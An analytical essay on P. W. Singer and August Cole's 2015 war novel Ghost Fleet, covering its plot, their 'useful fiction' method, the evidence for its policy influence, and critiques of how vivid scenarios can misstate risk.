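# Ghost Fleet: Singer and Cole's novel of a future US–China war and its use as "useful fiction"

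## The novel and the rules by which it was written

*Ghost Fleet: A Novel of the Next World War* is a techno-thriller by the American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole, published by Houghton Mifflin Harcourt on 30 June 2015. It is set during a near-future war in which China, with Russian help, cripples US forces through cyber attacks and strikes on satellites, then occupies Hawaii. Unusually for a thriller, it has about 400 endnotes, which cite the real technologies and trends behind the invented war. Singer and Cole have since turned this mixture into a method they call useful fiction, meaning stories built on documented research and written to inform or change real decisions. It is also called FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", a name modelled on terms such as SIGINT (signals intelligence).

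Neither Singer nor Cole had written a novel before. Singer, a political scientist, was a strategist at New America, a Washington think tank, and had written nonfiction books on private armies, military robots and cyberwar. Cole had covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, where he helped break the news that hackers had got into the F-35 fighter programme. By 2015 he was running a project on fiction and the future of warfare at the Atlantic Council, another think tank.

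Singer and Cole wanted to change what American planners worried about. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) recall that when they began work in 2012, most people in national security assumed a future of counterterrorism and counterinsurgency, and hoped to coax China into partnership. Singer and Cole expected rivalry between great powers, perhaps even a world war. They also thought that official plans neglected real weaknesses, such as a supply chain that an enemy could infiltrate. Singer had already written nonfiction about some of these subjects, but as Hsu reported in *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, he found that the novel was reaching military readers who had never read those books. Singer and Cole modeled the novel on Cold War fiction about a third world war, chiefly Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* and Sir John Hackett's *The Third World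 War*.

The title is the nickname of the National Defense Reserve Fleet, the old ships that the US government keeps in places like Suisun Bay, near San Francisco, in case it needs them again. In *Traveling Back to Look Ahead at the Future of War*, Cole and Singer ask whether a war could go badly enough for America to need those ships. The novel's plot more or less answers that question.

### How the war unfolds

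In the novel, a radiological "dirty bomb" explodes in Dhahran, the hub of the Saudi oil industry, the price of oil climbs to $290 a barrel, and the world economy collapses. In China, the Communist Party sends the army against rioting workers, but the army sides with the workers. Officers and business leaders then form a junta called the Directorate. The business leaders run the economy, the military runs security, and a joint council called the Presidium oversees both. In *La Flotte Fantôme*, the French edition of the novel (Singer and Cole, 2021), an American officer describes the Directorate as more popular and more competent than the Party it replaced.

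Then a Chinese survey ship finds an enormous gas field in the Mariana Trench, in waters that the United States counts as its own economic zone. Vice Admiral Wang argues for war before the Presidium. He cites Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval strategist, who told Americans that their growing output obliged them to look abroad whether they liked it or not. Wang says China is now in the same position. It needs energy, the US Congress keeps threatening energy sanctions, and the Americans will act once they hear about the gas. An electronics magnate on the council objects that China always has a choice, since it can buy anything anywhere. It is a good objection, and Wang never really answers it, appealing instead to destiny and to the day the army joined the crowd. On his way out he runs into a Russian delegation at the lift and realises that the council had already decided. American officers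 expect China's next war to be with Russia.

The first attacks target the systems that US forces use to coordinate. Malware gets into the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. In Singer and Cole's *How a teenage hacker might start World War III*, an excerpt from the novel, a student in a university cyber-militia uses that access to scramble GPS, so that some signals are off by two metres and others by two hundred kilometres. She could shut the whole system down, but her orders are to spread confusion. Lasers in orbit knock out American satellites, beginning with WGS-4. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Most of the focus in the national security ecosystem* (2025), that satellite carries communications for everything from Air Force satellites to Navy submarines.

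The F-35s' microchips have malicious code built in, which activates when the fighting starts and cripples the jets. This is a supply-chain attack, which is sabotage through a part or program that somebody corrupted before delivery.

China and Russia have also learned to track nuclear-powered vessels by their Cherenkov radiation, the bluish light given off by charged particles moving through water faster than light does. The plot depends heavily on this ability because it deprives the Navy of its missile submarines. Without it, a reader would wonder why Washington did not threaten to use nuclear weapons. Stratford (2016), in *Intelligence in Public Media*, a review in the CIA's journal, describes the nuclear arsenal at this point as partly disabled.

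With the Americans half blind, Russian jets bomb the bases on Okinawa, a freighter rams the locks of the Panama Canal, and an explosion splits the hull of the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* at Pearl Harbor. Cargo ships tie up in Honolulu and unload tanks while small drones fly overhead. Almost all of the US Pacific Fleet is gone, and Hawaii becomes a Chinese "Special Administrative Zone".

The rest of the book undoes these advantages one at a time. Surviving troops and civilians on Oahu fight the occupiers with methods that Americans learned from insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the book does include counterinsurgency, but with Americans as the insurgents. At a party, a Russian general had hidden a clue to the submarine tracking in small talk about *Star Trek*'s navigator, Chekov, whose name recalls the physicist Cherenkov. Washington works it out only after the war has begun, and borrows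 Polish diesel submarines, which have no reactor to reveal their position. A billionaire's private soldiers seize the Chinese space station.

The Navy goes back to its mothballed ships, most of them too old to contain the corrupted chips. The exception is the *Zumwalt*, a real, modern stealth destroyer. The Navy planned thirty-two ships of the class and bought three; in the novel, the admirals are glad to mothball this one during budget cuts. Its new weapon is a railgun, which launches a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. Singer and Cole are not quite claiming that old equipment beats new; in the 2025 interview, they say they are not Luddites and were arguing for balance.

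The United States retakes Hawaii. The war ends with both countries roughly where they stood before it, though still recovering from it. Russia breaks apart after a coup.

### The rules of useful fiction

Five years after the novel, Cole and Singer set out the rules of their method in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*. The story has to happen in the real world, with places a reader might recognise, such as a bar in Hawaii, and people who behave plausibly. It also has to include failure. They borrow Clausewitz's terms "fog" and "friction" for the confusion and breakdowns of war, and they dismiss stories in which everything goes to plan and the good side wins. Their second novel, *Burn-In* (2020), includes such a failure. An FBI agent has glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras, but the data network connects badly with the Washington police department's older gear because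 the two agencies have different budgets and buy their equipment separately. *Ghost Fleet* follows the rule about failure unevenly. American systems break down throughout the opening, but the raid on Okinawa goes so smoothly that the Russian commander, who loses five aircraft, can hardly believe it.

Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development. A hero who breaks into a computer system, for example, has to exploit a weakness that researchers have already exposed. Singer gave this rule in a 2015 interview with *The American Conservative*, reprinted on the novel's website as *Q & A about Ghost Fleet*, saying that a technology had to be in research and development, at the prototype stage, or in operational use. On *Ghost Fleet*, the book's page on his own website, he promises more loosely that every technology "is real, or could be soon", which allows much more. Even the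 stricter rule allows weapons that never enter service. The Navy was developing a railgun when the novel came out, but later gave it up (too early, in the authors' opinion).

The time horizon has to be short, a generation or two at most. Cole and Singer argue that beyond that, the forces of change could lead in so many directions that the writing becomes magic rather than science. They compare weapons programmes and wargames planned confidently into the 2080s with what anyone in 1980 could have foreseen about 2020.

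The research should be as disciplined as for nonfiction. For *Ghost Fleet*, Singer and Cole talked to destroyer captains, fighter pilots, Chinese generals and members of the hacker collective Anonymous, and found contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The writer should then cite sources in notes, to credit the people who did the original research and help curious readers find out more. Cole and Singer add that notes can "heighten the experience", because the reader learns that the frightening part is based on fact.

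None of this is useful if nobody finishes the book, so the most important rule for the fiction is to keep people reading to the end, mainly through the characters. Someone once approached Cole and Singer wanting to write a *Ghost Fleet* for US health policy. They asked who the characters were, but the person did not know, and the project went no further. Their own novel is middling by this standard. Stratford enjoyed it but found that the characters tended toward cliché, and blamed Singer and Cole's inexperience with fiction.

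These rules easily distinguish useful fiction from science fiction, which may invent whatever the story needs. Singer's example is the transporter in *Star Trek*, which the show's makers invented because a shuttlecraft prop would have cost too much.

Useful fiction is harder to distinguish from forecasting. A forecaster says what will probably happen, and anyone can later check the forecast against events. *Ghost Fleet* opens with a notice that it is fiction and not prediction, and Singer said in 2015 that the best outcome would be for the book to help prevent the war it describes. Yet the 2020 article allows that useful fiction can sometimes be "an act of prediction", and Singer and Cole now keep track of "Ghost Fleet moments", real events that resemble something in the novel. If they count these matches in the book's favour, they should also count its misses against it.

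Unlike a novel, a wargame has opposing players. The Williams Foundation (2016), an Australian defence think tank, published an argument that fiction has an advantage because it is free of the limits on people, money, time and technology that constrain games and exercises. But fiction also lacks an opponent who can refuse to walk into a trap, and wargame organisers learn something when that happens. Singer and Cole organised wargames at the Pentagon and used the lessons in the book, but they chose every move for both sides in the finished plot.

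### From source to scene

The malware that gets into the DIA is a good example of the method. The agency's networks in the novel are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet, so an ordinary hacker cannot reach them.

In January 2014 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), reported that the NSA could cross such gaps. The report, which beSpacific quotes, describes a covert radio channel, in use since at least 2008, that relied on tiny circuit boards and USB cards hidden in the target computers. The devices could broadcast stolen data to relay stations up to eight miles away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*. WORLD's *NSA's 21st century hacking tool* reports that a field station could also send malware to the machine, but only after an agent had planted the transceiver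 or tricked the target into installing it.

Singer told an interviewer in 2015 that an early scene in the novel takes hacks from the files leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and uses them against American intelligence agencies. In the DIA scene, a Venezuelan refugee who was once a doctor and now works as a gardener outside the headquarters is looking at pictures of his granddaughter on his tablet. The file, sent from Caracas, carries hidden malware. When an analyst hurries past, the tablet detects the radio chip in her security badge. Isegoria's *Once it was deployed, it offered inspiration for anyone, including one’s enemies* (2019) reproduces the passage, in which a wireless network forms "for exactly 0.03 seconds", long enough for the malware to jump. Once inside, the malware links up with files that look harmless to the automatic defences, rearranges them into something new,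 and spreads through the subnetworks. The narrator credits the NSA with pioneering the idea.

The source shows that radio can carry malicious code into a computer with no internet connection, and that an intelligence agency had been doing this for years. An air gap is therefore not a sure defence. The real technique required agents to get a device inside the target. The novel removes this hardest step by replacing the device with a badge the analyst already carries and an unwitting gardener. The evidence therefore shows that something close to the scene is feasible, but not how often such an intrusion would get past the DIA's defences or whether a Chinese government would use it to start a war.

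The corrupted F-35 chips have the same gap, and the only evidence cited is a single number. When an interviewer asked about the claim that a potential enemy makes 78 per cent of the jet's microchips, Singer replied that the figure was exact and that the book cites it from a DARPA presentation. If accurate, the figure shows that China would have an opportunity to tamper with the chips, but not that anyone has done so, that a tampered chip would pass inspection, or that it would stay dormant for years and then work when needed.

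Each note supports only one part of the war, but the war needs all the parts to work together. If the opening attack depended on six such steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about one time in sixty-four, however good the six notes were.

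## The case for: fiction reaches people who make decisions

Supporters of useful fiction can accept that the war in *Ghost Fleet* is unlikely to happen as written, because their main argument is that fiction reaches people who make decisions. Research on a danger does no good if nobody in authority reads it, and supporters think a story is the best way to get it read. When Singer (2023) recommended the method to the House Armed Services Committee, he said he wanted to give the research in white papers and memos more impact, not to replace those documents.

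The first of the three benefits Cole and Singer claim is comprehension. Officials often have to make decisions about subjects they have no background in, such as quantum computing, and a character can lead them through a world where the new thing already exists. Stratford's review of *Ghost Fleet* in the CIA's journal discusses a diplomatic party where everybody's glasses, jewellery and watches are recording all the time, and one guest has an antenna under her skin. The scene leads Stratford to ask how a case officer, whose job is to recruit and run spies, could work in such a room, a question the CIA really does have to answer.

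Cole and Singer also argue that emotion, not just understanding, leads people to act. Their example is "A Warning from Tomorrow", a short story they wrote for the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body set up to devise a national cybersecurity strategy. According to Cole and Singer, the commission feared that officials would ignore its 182-page report, published in March 2020, as they had ignored reports on terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. So the report opens with the story instead of an ordinary preface, and the commission's proposals come straight after it. The story's main character is a congressional staffer who has to draft legislation after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington. That was a clever choice, since congressional staffers were among the people the commission most needed to persuade.

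Congress later created a National Cyber Director, as the commission had recommended. But the commission's co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, sat in Congress and could press for the recommendations themselves, so it is hard to say what the story added.

The last benefit is that fiction holds people's attention. They finish novels and recommend them to friends, which they rarely do with a PowerPoint. Cole and Singer compare their method to blending spinach into a child's fruit smoothie. The comparison is a little unfair to Ghost Fleet, which openly lists its research in endnotes.

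### How a story might change a mind

Cole and Singer take their psychology mainly from *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), an article by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave. A synthetic experience is a fictional event that readers process much as if they had witnessed it. The idea is roughly that an absorbing story "transports" readers into its world, where they are less inclined to check what they are told. In their memory, what they learn from the story mixes with what they know from briefings and from life. When something unexpected happens, they compare it with cases they remember, some of which may be fictional.

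Daniel and Musgrave think that a lifetime of experiences from fiction can make an issue seem more or less important and change people's opinions about which strategies work. These experiences can also reinforce mistakes, because a story doesn't have to be accurate to influence people.

Daniel and Musgrave's main case is Tom Clancy, whose *Red Storm Rising* was one of the models for *Ghost Fleet*. American politicians cited Clancy's novels in Congress, and news organisations sought his comments almost immediately after the attacks of 11 September. Daniel and Musgrave chose to study senior officials and national security, where sceptical colleagues would least expect a thriller to matter.

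In *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium on the article, Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019) questioned how much this evidence proves. Valerie Hudson, who studies how governments make foreign policy, had no doubt that stories influence people, but she argued that the influence is very hard to show. Ronald Reagan enjoyed Clancy's novels, but to show that they shaped his administration's foreign policy, one would need to know that his colleagues knew them too, because an allusion doesn't persuade people who don't recognise it. Hudson doubted that many stories are still so widely known, noting that in 2003 the Pentagon had to screen *The Battle of Algiers* because so few officers knew the film. She added that people take in many stories that contradict one another, and that after decades of research psychologists are still not sure whether watching violence makes people violent.

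David Sylvan, another contributor, raised the possibility that politicians who quoted Clancy had picked up his books because they already agreed with them.

Daniel and Musgrave conceded in their reply that there would probably never be another Clancy, and that Hudson was right that their modest claims did not make for an inspiring research programme. But they thought more fragmented media would make influence easier to study, because researchers could compare audiences who watch different things. They also proposed experiments to put bounds on the size of the effect. They did not really answer Sylvan's point about selection.

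Both objections apply somewhat less to *Ghost Fleet* than to Clancy's novels. The book only has to be familiar inside the armed forces, and a service can arrange that by telling its people to read it. An officer who reads it on orders has not chosen it out of sympathy with its argument, although the general who gave the order may have. A staff college could test the effect fairly easily by giving half a class the novel and the other half a paper containing the same facts, then comparing how the two groups play a wargame a few months later.

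Cole and Singer cite Daniel and Musgrave as outside confirmation that *Ghost Fleet* had an impact. They quote the pair as writing that the novel's reception "suggests something about assumptions within the military establishment" and, after an ellipsis, that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than conventional arguments. The first part concerns what the military already assumed, and the second is qualified by "may". When Kathleen Brennan, also writing in the symposium, took the passage as praise, Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had only described the novel's reception. They had also suggested that the novel might play a role like that of earlier next-war fiction, such as *The Battle of Dorking*, a Victorian story about a German invasion of England. Their work gives useful fiction a plausible mechanism, but it does not show that *Ghost Fleet* changed any policy.

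### How good is the evidence of influence?

The best-supported claim is that military leaders wanted their people to read the novel. In *Book describes new Pearl Harbor attack, this time by China*, a December 2016 article for the news agency AFP, Barthelemy (2016) reported that several senior US officers had told their troops to read it. Singer says on his website that it has been on the professional reading lists of the US Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, the CIA, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the Royal Australian Navy. These lists contain books that a service's leaders recommend or assign to its members. This is Singer's own tally, but services generally publish such lists, so a false entry would be easy to expose. The lists don't show how many people read the book or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

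The briefings are a little harder to check. By 2020, Cole and Singer said they had been invited to discuss the novel's real-world lessons at more than 75 military and government organisations, including the White House, the Australian Parliament, the CIA and NATO. Journalists saw some of the briefings. The Wall Street Journal described Singer telling a dozen Air Force officers at the Pentagon that a third world war was, in the words of the Rolling Stones, "just a shot away".

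The same article shows why it is hard to credit the story alone. The Army, Navy and Air Force already had two of Singer's earlier books on their reading lists, and he often briefed military leaders on his research, so he would have got some of those meetings without writing a novel. Still, Cole and Singer say that *Ghost Fleet* had more effect on policy than any of their nonfiction or journalism. If so, Singer's reputation cannot easily explain all of the novel's influence. But the novel also came out as Washington was growing more worried about China, which would have helped any book on the subject.

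The evidence is weakest for the investigations. Cole and Singer describe a meeting in the "Tank", the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff confer. When an admiral yawned and the admiral next to him asked why, he said that he had been up late reading *Ghost Fleet* and that it had scared the hell out of him, partly because one of its nightmare scenarios touched his own programme and had an endnote showing that it was not made up. The other admiral promised to look into it, and this eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness.

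If true, this is the method working exactly as intended, with the plot keeping the admiral awake and the note stopping him from dismissing it. But Cole and Singer do not name the admirals, the weakness or the investigation, and they presumably heard the story second-hand. They refer elsewhere in the article to "multiple investigations" of subjects such as supply-chain security. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* lists three government investigations, along with changes to military training and testimony before Congress, but reports all of these as things that the authors "have claimed". (Cole and Singer also say that Chinese intelligence agents began turning up at their book signings, which is a good story and impossible to check.)

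The supply-chain example has another difficulty. Singer took his figure for Chinese-made chips in the F-35 from a DARPA presentation, so somebody in the Pentagon knew about the problem before the novel appeared, and an investigation might have happened anyway. Supporters could answer that this is how useful fiction should work, since DARPA had the fact and the novel got an admiral to worry about it. That answer is reasonable, and even one official document crediting the novel would do a lot to support it.

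### The ships called Ghost Fleet

The most concrete claim is that the US Navy named a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships "Ghost Fleet", which Cole and Singer present as an example of the book "being woven into policy shifts".

The programme did exist, under the full name Ghost Fleet Overlord, and it tested large vessels that could sail themselves. According to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021), one of them, the *Nomad*, travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast through the Panama Canal to the West Coast, almost all of it autonomously.

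The Ghost Fleet project began in the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing equipment. In 2017 the office asked Congress for $206 million to start the project. Its director, William Roper, told a Senate subcommittee that May that the office and the Navy were converting existing vessels into autonomous "ghost fleets", which could carry out dangerous missions without putting critical ships at risk. "Ghost" is a fairly obvious name for an uncrewed ship. Roper or a colleague may have had the novel in mind, since it had been out for nearly two years, but Cole and Singer offer no evidence of a link beyond the shared name.

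"Ghost fleet" was already the nickname of the mothballed reserve ships before Singer and Cole used it. In the novel, those ships have crews and are valuable because they are low-tech, so they are nearly the opposite of Roper's ghost fleet.

The $3.6 billion cost is doubtful too. Cole and Singer cite a March 2019 USNI News story for it, but that story, as reproduced in War News Updates' *Navy Wants 10-Ship Armed Unmanned 'Ghost Fleet' To Supplement Its Manned Force* (2019), says the Navy had budgeted $400 million for two ships in 2020 and planned to spend about $2.7 billion by 2024. C4ISRNET's *A classified Pentagon maritime drone program is about to get its moment* also gives $2.7 billion. Tiron's *'Ghost Fleet' Aimed at China, Russia Spooks Some in Congress* gives almost $5 billion, but for the Navy's drone ships more broadly.

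These were also plans for future purchases, and the $2.7 billion was for the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, a new class that would follow the Overlord experiment. The War Zone's *Ghost Fleet Overlord* records that the Pentagon ended its own Ghost Fleet programme in January 2022 and arranged to hand its four ships to the Navy. Even if Roper's office took the name from the novel, that would show only that somebody there liked the title, not that the Pentagon built the ships because of the book.

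### From a novel to a business

Singer and Cole now sell the method through their company, Useful Fiction, which offers commissioned stories, workshops, graphic novellas and executive briefings. One of its pages puts trademark signs after both "Useful Fiction" and "FICINT". In 2025, Singer and Cole said they had worked with over 60 partners, including every US military service, NATO members and Fortune 100 companies.

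Some of this work is public. *The Fourth Age* (Cole and Singer, 2023) is a collection of short stories about the future of special operations, produced for the US military's Joint Special Operations University. The publications listed on P.W. Singer's *Useful Fiction* page include stories for the British defence laboratory DSTL in 2023 and *Operation LOCK-IN*, for US Special Operations Command, in June 2026.

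The largest known commission is *Task Force Talon*, a novel for the US Army that Singer and Cole had finished by September 2025. It follows a young officer defending an allied country, and is supposed to teach the doctrine in the Army's Field Manual 3-0 along with lessons from recent wars. *Ghost Fleet* told the armed forces that their assumptions were wrong, whereas this novel helps the Army, which commissioned it, to spread ideas it has already adopted. Singer is open about this use of fiction. He said that programmes of organisational change are more likely to succeed when people see themselves as "heroes in this story of change, rather than victims of it" (quoted in Seck, 2024, *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare*). However, a notice in *The Fourth Age*, another commissioned work, says that its stories are meant to start discussion and might "challenge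 established thought".

In February 2026, Defense One (2026), a national-security news site, launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of short stories by Singer and Cole. The first story was about space, special operations forces and China's growing presence in Latin America. Singer described the stories as tools for better thinking.

Useful fiction, or something close to it, also has advocates outside the company. *Imagine and Adapt* (October 2026), from the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict, recommended eight novels and called fiction a "key, but often overlooked" way to prepare leaders for future wars. It called a trilogy by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis the "gold standard of the genre". Other advocates claim more than they should. In *FICINT and Warfighting Assumptions*, the thriller writer Galdorisi (2023) says he predicted Vladimir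 Putin's invasion of an Eastern European neighbour in a novel he began in 2019, but Russia had already seized Crimea from Ukraine by then.

The tally of briefings, the investigations and the $3.6 billion all come from two people whose company benefits when clients believe that stories change policy. The claims may still be true, and military clients may well insist on secrecy, but this commercial interest is a good reason to want a second source. Press coverage does not always provide an independent one. Seck's article ends with a disclosure that the reporter had worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction, and Defense One now publishes the pair's stories.

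Having sixty partners is decent evidence that organisations like the product, but much weaker evidence that it changes their decisions, since organisations also pay for things that may not affect decisions, such as motivational speeches. Singer and Cole make their boldest claim in the 2025 interview, where they say their method has helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise". They do not name the investments or the clients.

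## The case against: a vivid story can misstate the risk

If stories can persuade the Pentagon to spend billions, as Singer and Cole believe, it matters whether those stories describe the danger accurately. Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, thought in 2015 that *Ghost Fleet* badly misled readers about it. His contribution to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet* series is rude about almost everything in the novel, including the characters, who he thinks have less depth than stick figures. His most serious complaint, though, is about probability.

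Murphy accepts that any one of the American failures in the plot may be fairly likely, but the plot needs all of them. He compares this to predicting that a coin will land heads many times in a row. After a real war, people can explain each event and the outcome seems natural, but a planner thinking about a future war has to consider all the other ways it could go.

Murphy gives no figures, but the odds of success can be low even if each step is more likely than not to succeed. Suppose the opening attack needs ten things to go right for China, such as the malware reaching the Defense Intelligence Agency, the corrupted chips passing inspection, Russia joining in and American intelligence missing the preparations. If each has a 70 per cent chance, independent of the others, the chance of all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Each step would need a chance of about 93 per cent for the whole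 attack to have an even chance of success.

Murphy thinks the endnotes make matters worse, because they increase confidence in the story without changing its real probability. This is slightly too strong, since someone who doubted that malware could cross an air gap has good reason to reconsider after reading about the NSA's radio devices. But raising the probability of one of the ten steps from 50 to 70 per cent only raises the probability of the whole attack from 2 to 3 per cent. The risk is that a reader who has found many notes to be sound begins to trust the whole story.

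Even professional forecasters make this kind of mistake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because the suspension happens in both. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the first and 0.47 per cent for the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

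The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by giving the analysts a reason for it. A defender of useful fiction could argue that this detail helped, because the analysts who saw only the suspension may have guessed too low when they couldn't think of a cause. The experiment can't rule that out. But adding one clause was enough to make the estimate for the invasion and suspension together higher than the estimate for the suspension alone, which can't be right, and *Ghost Fleet* adds about 400 pages of detail.

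### Acting on an unlikely story

The assumption of independence is the easiest part of the calculation to attack, since failures can share a cause. If Chinese hackers had spent years inside American defence companies, that one success might help them to corrupt the chips, enter the networks and find the satellites' weak points. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they have done this, and that it would raise the chance of each of the ten steps to 95 per cent. If they haven't, each step has a chance of about 64 per cent. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises from about 3 per cent to about 13 per cent.

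So Murphy's coins can exaggerate how unlikely a disaster is. But much of *Ghost Fleet*'s plot consists of events that don't make one another more likely. Hacking a chip factory doesn't help China see submarines from space or persuade Moscow to join the war. Some of the steps even make others less likely, because the more closely Russian and Chinese officers plan a joint attack, the more likely somebody in Washington is to hear about it.

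Another reply is that people sensibly insure against rare disasters. Murphy anticipates this when he asks how much anyone should pay to eliminate a risk whose probability is close to zero. Suppose that losing Hawaii and the Pacific Fleet would cost $2 trillion. On a simple expected-cost calculation, removing a 3 per cent chance of that loss would be worth up to $60 billion, but removing a 0.03 per cent chance would be worth only up to $600 million. The novel makes the loss vivid, but a planner can't use it to work out which of these budgets is right.

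The reply that holds up best is the more modest one that malicious code in a fighter's chips is worth finding even if nobody ever invades Hawaii. The case for looking then depends on how likely that one fault is and how much damage it could do. The admiral who supposedly lost sleep over a threat to his own programme was using the book in this way. If so, the other nine steps and the occupation of Hawaii shouldn't affect how much he spends. A report on microchips would be a better basis for the budget, though he might not read it if it were dull.

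### Missing reasons and missing nuclear weapons

Robert Farley, a political scientist who reviewed the novel for The Diplomat (2015), finished it with no idea why China went to war or why Russia joined. This is a bit unfair, since Admiral Wang gives his reasons at some length, but they don't explain the war that follows. A government that wants to secure a gas field in the Mariana Trench has no obvious need to occupy Honolulu, some 6,000 kilometres away.

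Farley's objection matters beyond the plot because the reasons for a war affect what each side tries to capture, how far it will escalate and how long it is willing to fight. Without those reasons, readers can't easily judge whether a new weapon would decide the outcome. Farley also finds it suspicious that the Chinese and Russians exploit every flaw in the American bureaucracy while apparently having none in their own. Under Singer and Cole's own rules, fog and friction should affect both sides.

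On his blog, Farley suggested that Singer and Cole should have followed Sir John Hackett, who largely gave up on characters to focus on decisions inside NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He admits that this made Hackett's book less gripping than Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, and being less gripping is a serious drawback for useful fiction.

Mark Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel who teaches at the service's Air University, credits *Ghost Fleet* with popularising the idea that the United States and China could go to war. But in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), he also calls the novel "starkly astrategic". Singer and Cole replace the Communist Party with the Directorate, which spares them from dealing with the Party's real goals and limits. The novel also barely includes the risk of nuclear escalation, which Jacobsen thinks would overshadow any real war.

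The submarine tracking explains part of that absence, but the deal for the Polish submarines undermines the explanation. Washington gives Poland ten thermonuclear bombs in exchange, so that Poland can deter Russia. The Americans therefore still have working bombs and still believe in deterrence, yet nuclear threats play almost no part in the fight over Hawaii.

Jacobsen compares the book with two later novels. In *2034* (2021), by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, a clash in the South China Sea and the hijacking of an F-35 over Iran set off a crisis that nobody can control and that ends in nuclear war. Much of the story takes place in conference rooms and embassies. Jacobsen finds it stronger than *Ghost Fleet* on miscalculation but weaker on the fighting, from which the US Air Force is absent. *White Sun War* (2023), by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, describes a Chinese invasion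 of Taiwan in 2028 that begins under cover of a military exercise. Jacobsen considers it the most realistic of the three because allies behave plausibly and leaders on both sides worry about politics at home, but Ryan also avoids the nuclear question.

All three novels need a contrivance to stop the war: a railgun in *Ghost Fleet*, another country's intervention in *2034*, and extraordinary American capabilities held back until the climax in *White Sun War*. Jacobsen thinks the novelists struggle because a US–China war would be a catastrophe with no clear end, not because they lack imagination. A class that read all three would at least see how much depends on each author's choices, which is hard to notice from *Ghost Fleet* alone.

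Jacobsen's other main criticism is that *Ghost Fleet* is fundamentally about gadgets. An admiral predicts that the railgun could change the entire war, and the story ends with a railgun round hitting its target. Jacobsen sees this as the familiar American mistake of believing that superior technology and grit will win battles and that those victories will bring strategic success.

In their 2025 interview, Singer and Cole rejected a similar criticism from an unnamed American military professor. The professor had taken them for techno-optimists, when they had meant to show that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. Adin Dobkin, who wrote a much kinder review for The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet* series, agreed that they don't follow technology blindly. The novel's opening supports them, since the most advanced American aircraft fail and old ships become valuable. But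 a reader could easily conclude from the ending that the Americans' mistake was to trust the wrong gadget, which supports Jacobsen's criticism.

### How other people have used the book

In March 2018, the party of Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and now its president, posted a speech in which he said foreign studies had declared Indonesia "no more in 2030". Indoleft's *Author of sci-fi novel quoted by Prabowo in fiery campaign speech* (2018) identifies the supposed study as *Ghost Fleet*, which mentions in passing that Indonesia fell apart after a second war in Timor. Prabowo had already referred to the novel by name in a September 2017 speech at the University of Indonesia, according to Asia-Pacific Solidarity.

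Prabowo defended the book when the story broke. Tempo's *Prabowo Clarifies Statement of Indonesia No Longer Exist in 2030* reports his argument that strategic intelligence experts write such scenarios, though they may take the form of a novel. Coconuts' *‘Ghost Fleet’ fiasco* adds that he called this "scenario writing" and said Singer and Cole had based it on scientific studies. Cole tweeted, "Fiction, not prediction right?" Singer replied, "Ask the Indonesian general".

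Prabowo's defence resembles how Singer and Cole promote the novel, as the work of security experts who did their research. He wrongly assumed that the research covered everything. Singer and Cole's rules tie the technology to real research but not the politics, so they could break up Indonesia in the novel without showing that this was likely. A reader who hears that the book has hundreds of notes may not see this distinction.

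A Chinese officer reviewed the novel for a Chinese military college and wrote that Singer and Cole wanted to justify an American military build-up in order to start a war with China, according to the two men, whose account is the only one available. They reply that the war in the book neither starts nor ends well for the United States. This is a good answer to the accusation that they want a war but a poor one to the accusation that they want a build-up, because a story in which an unprepared country is nearly beaten is a traditional way to argue for more weapons, as *The Battle of Dorking* did in Victorian Britain.

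The Danish professor Anders Engberg-Pedersen makes a related criticism without suggesting that Singer and Cole want war. *The war and the future, fictional or not*, a blog post, translates part of his interview with the newspaper *Politiken*. Engberg-Pedersen calls an earlier writer's hostile picture of the French a form of propaganda, and the newspaper reports that he thinks the same can be said of *Ghost Fleet*. He argues that the novel helps to create a threat picture, which people can then use to raise money for rearmament. (He also thinks it is an "absolutely awful novel".)

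China's military growth is real and a threat picture can be accurate, so "manufacturing enemies" would be too strong a description of what Singer and Cole did. But they invented a Chinese government that chooses to attack Hawaii and gave it no convincing reason to do so. Officers on both sides who read the novel may take it as evidence of the other side's intentions.

### The forecasting record

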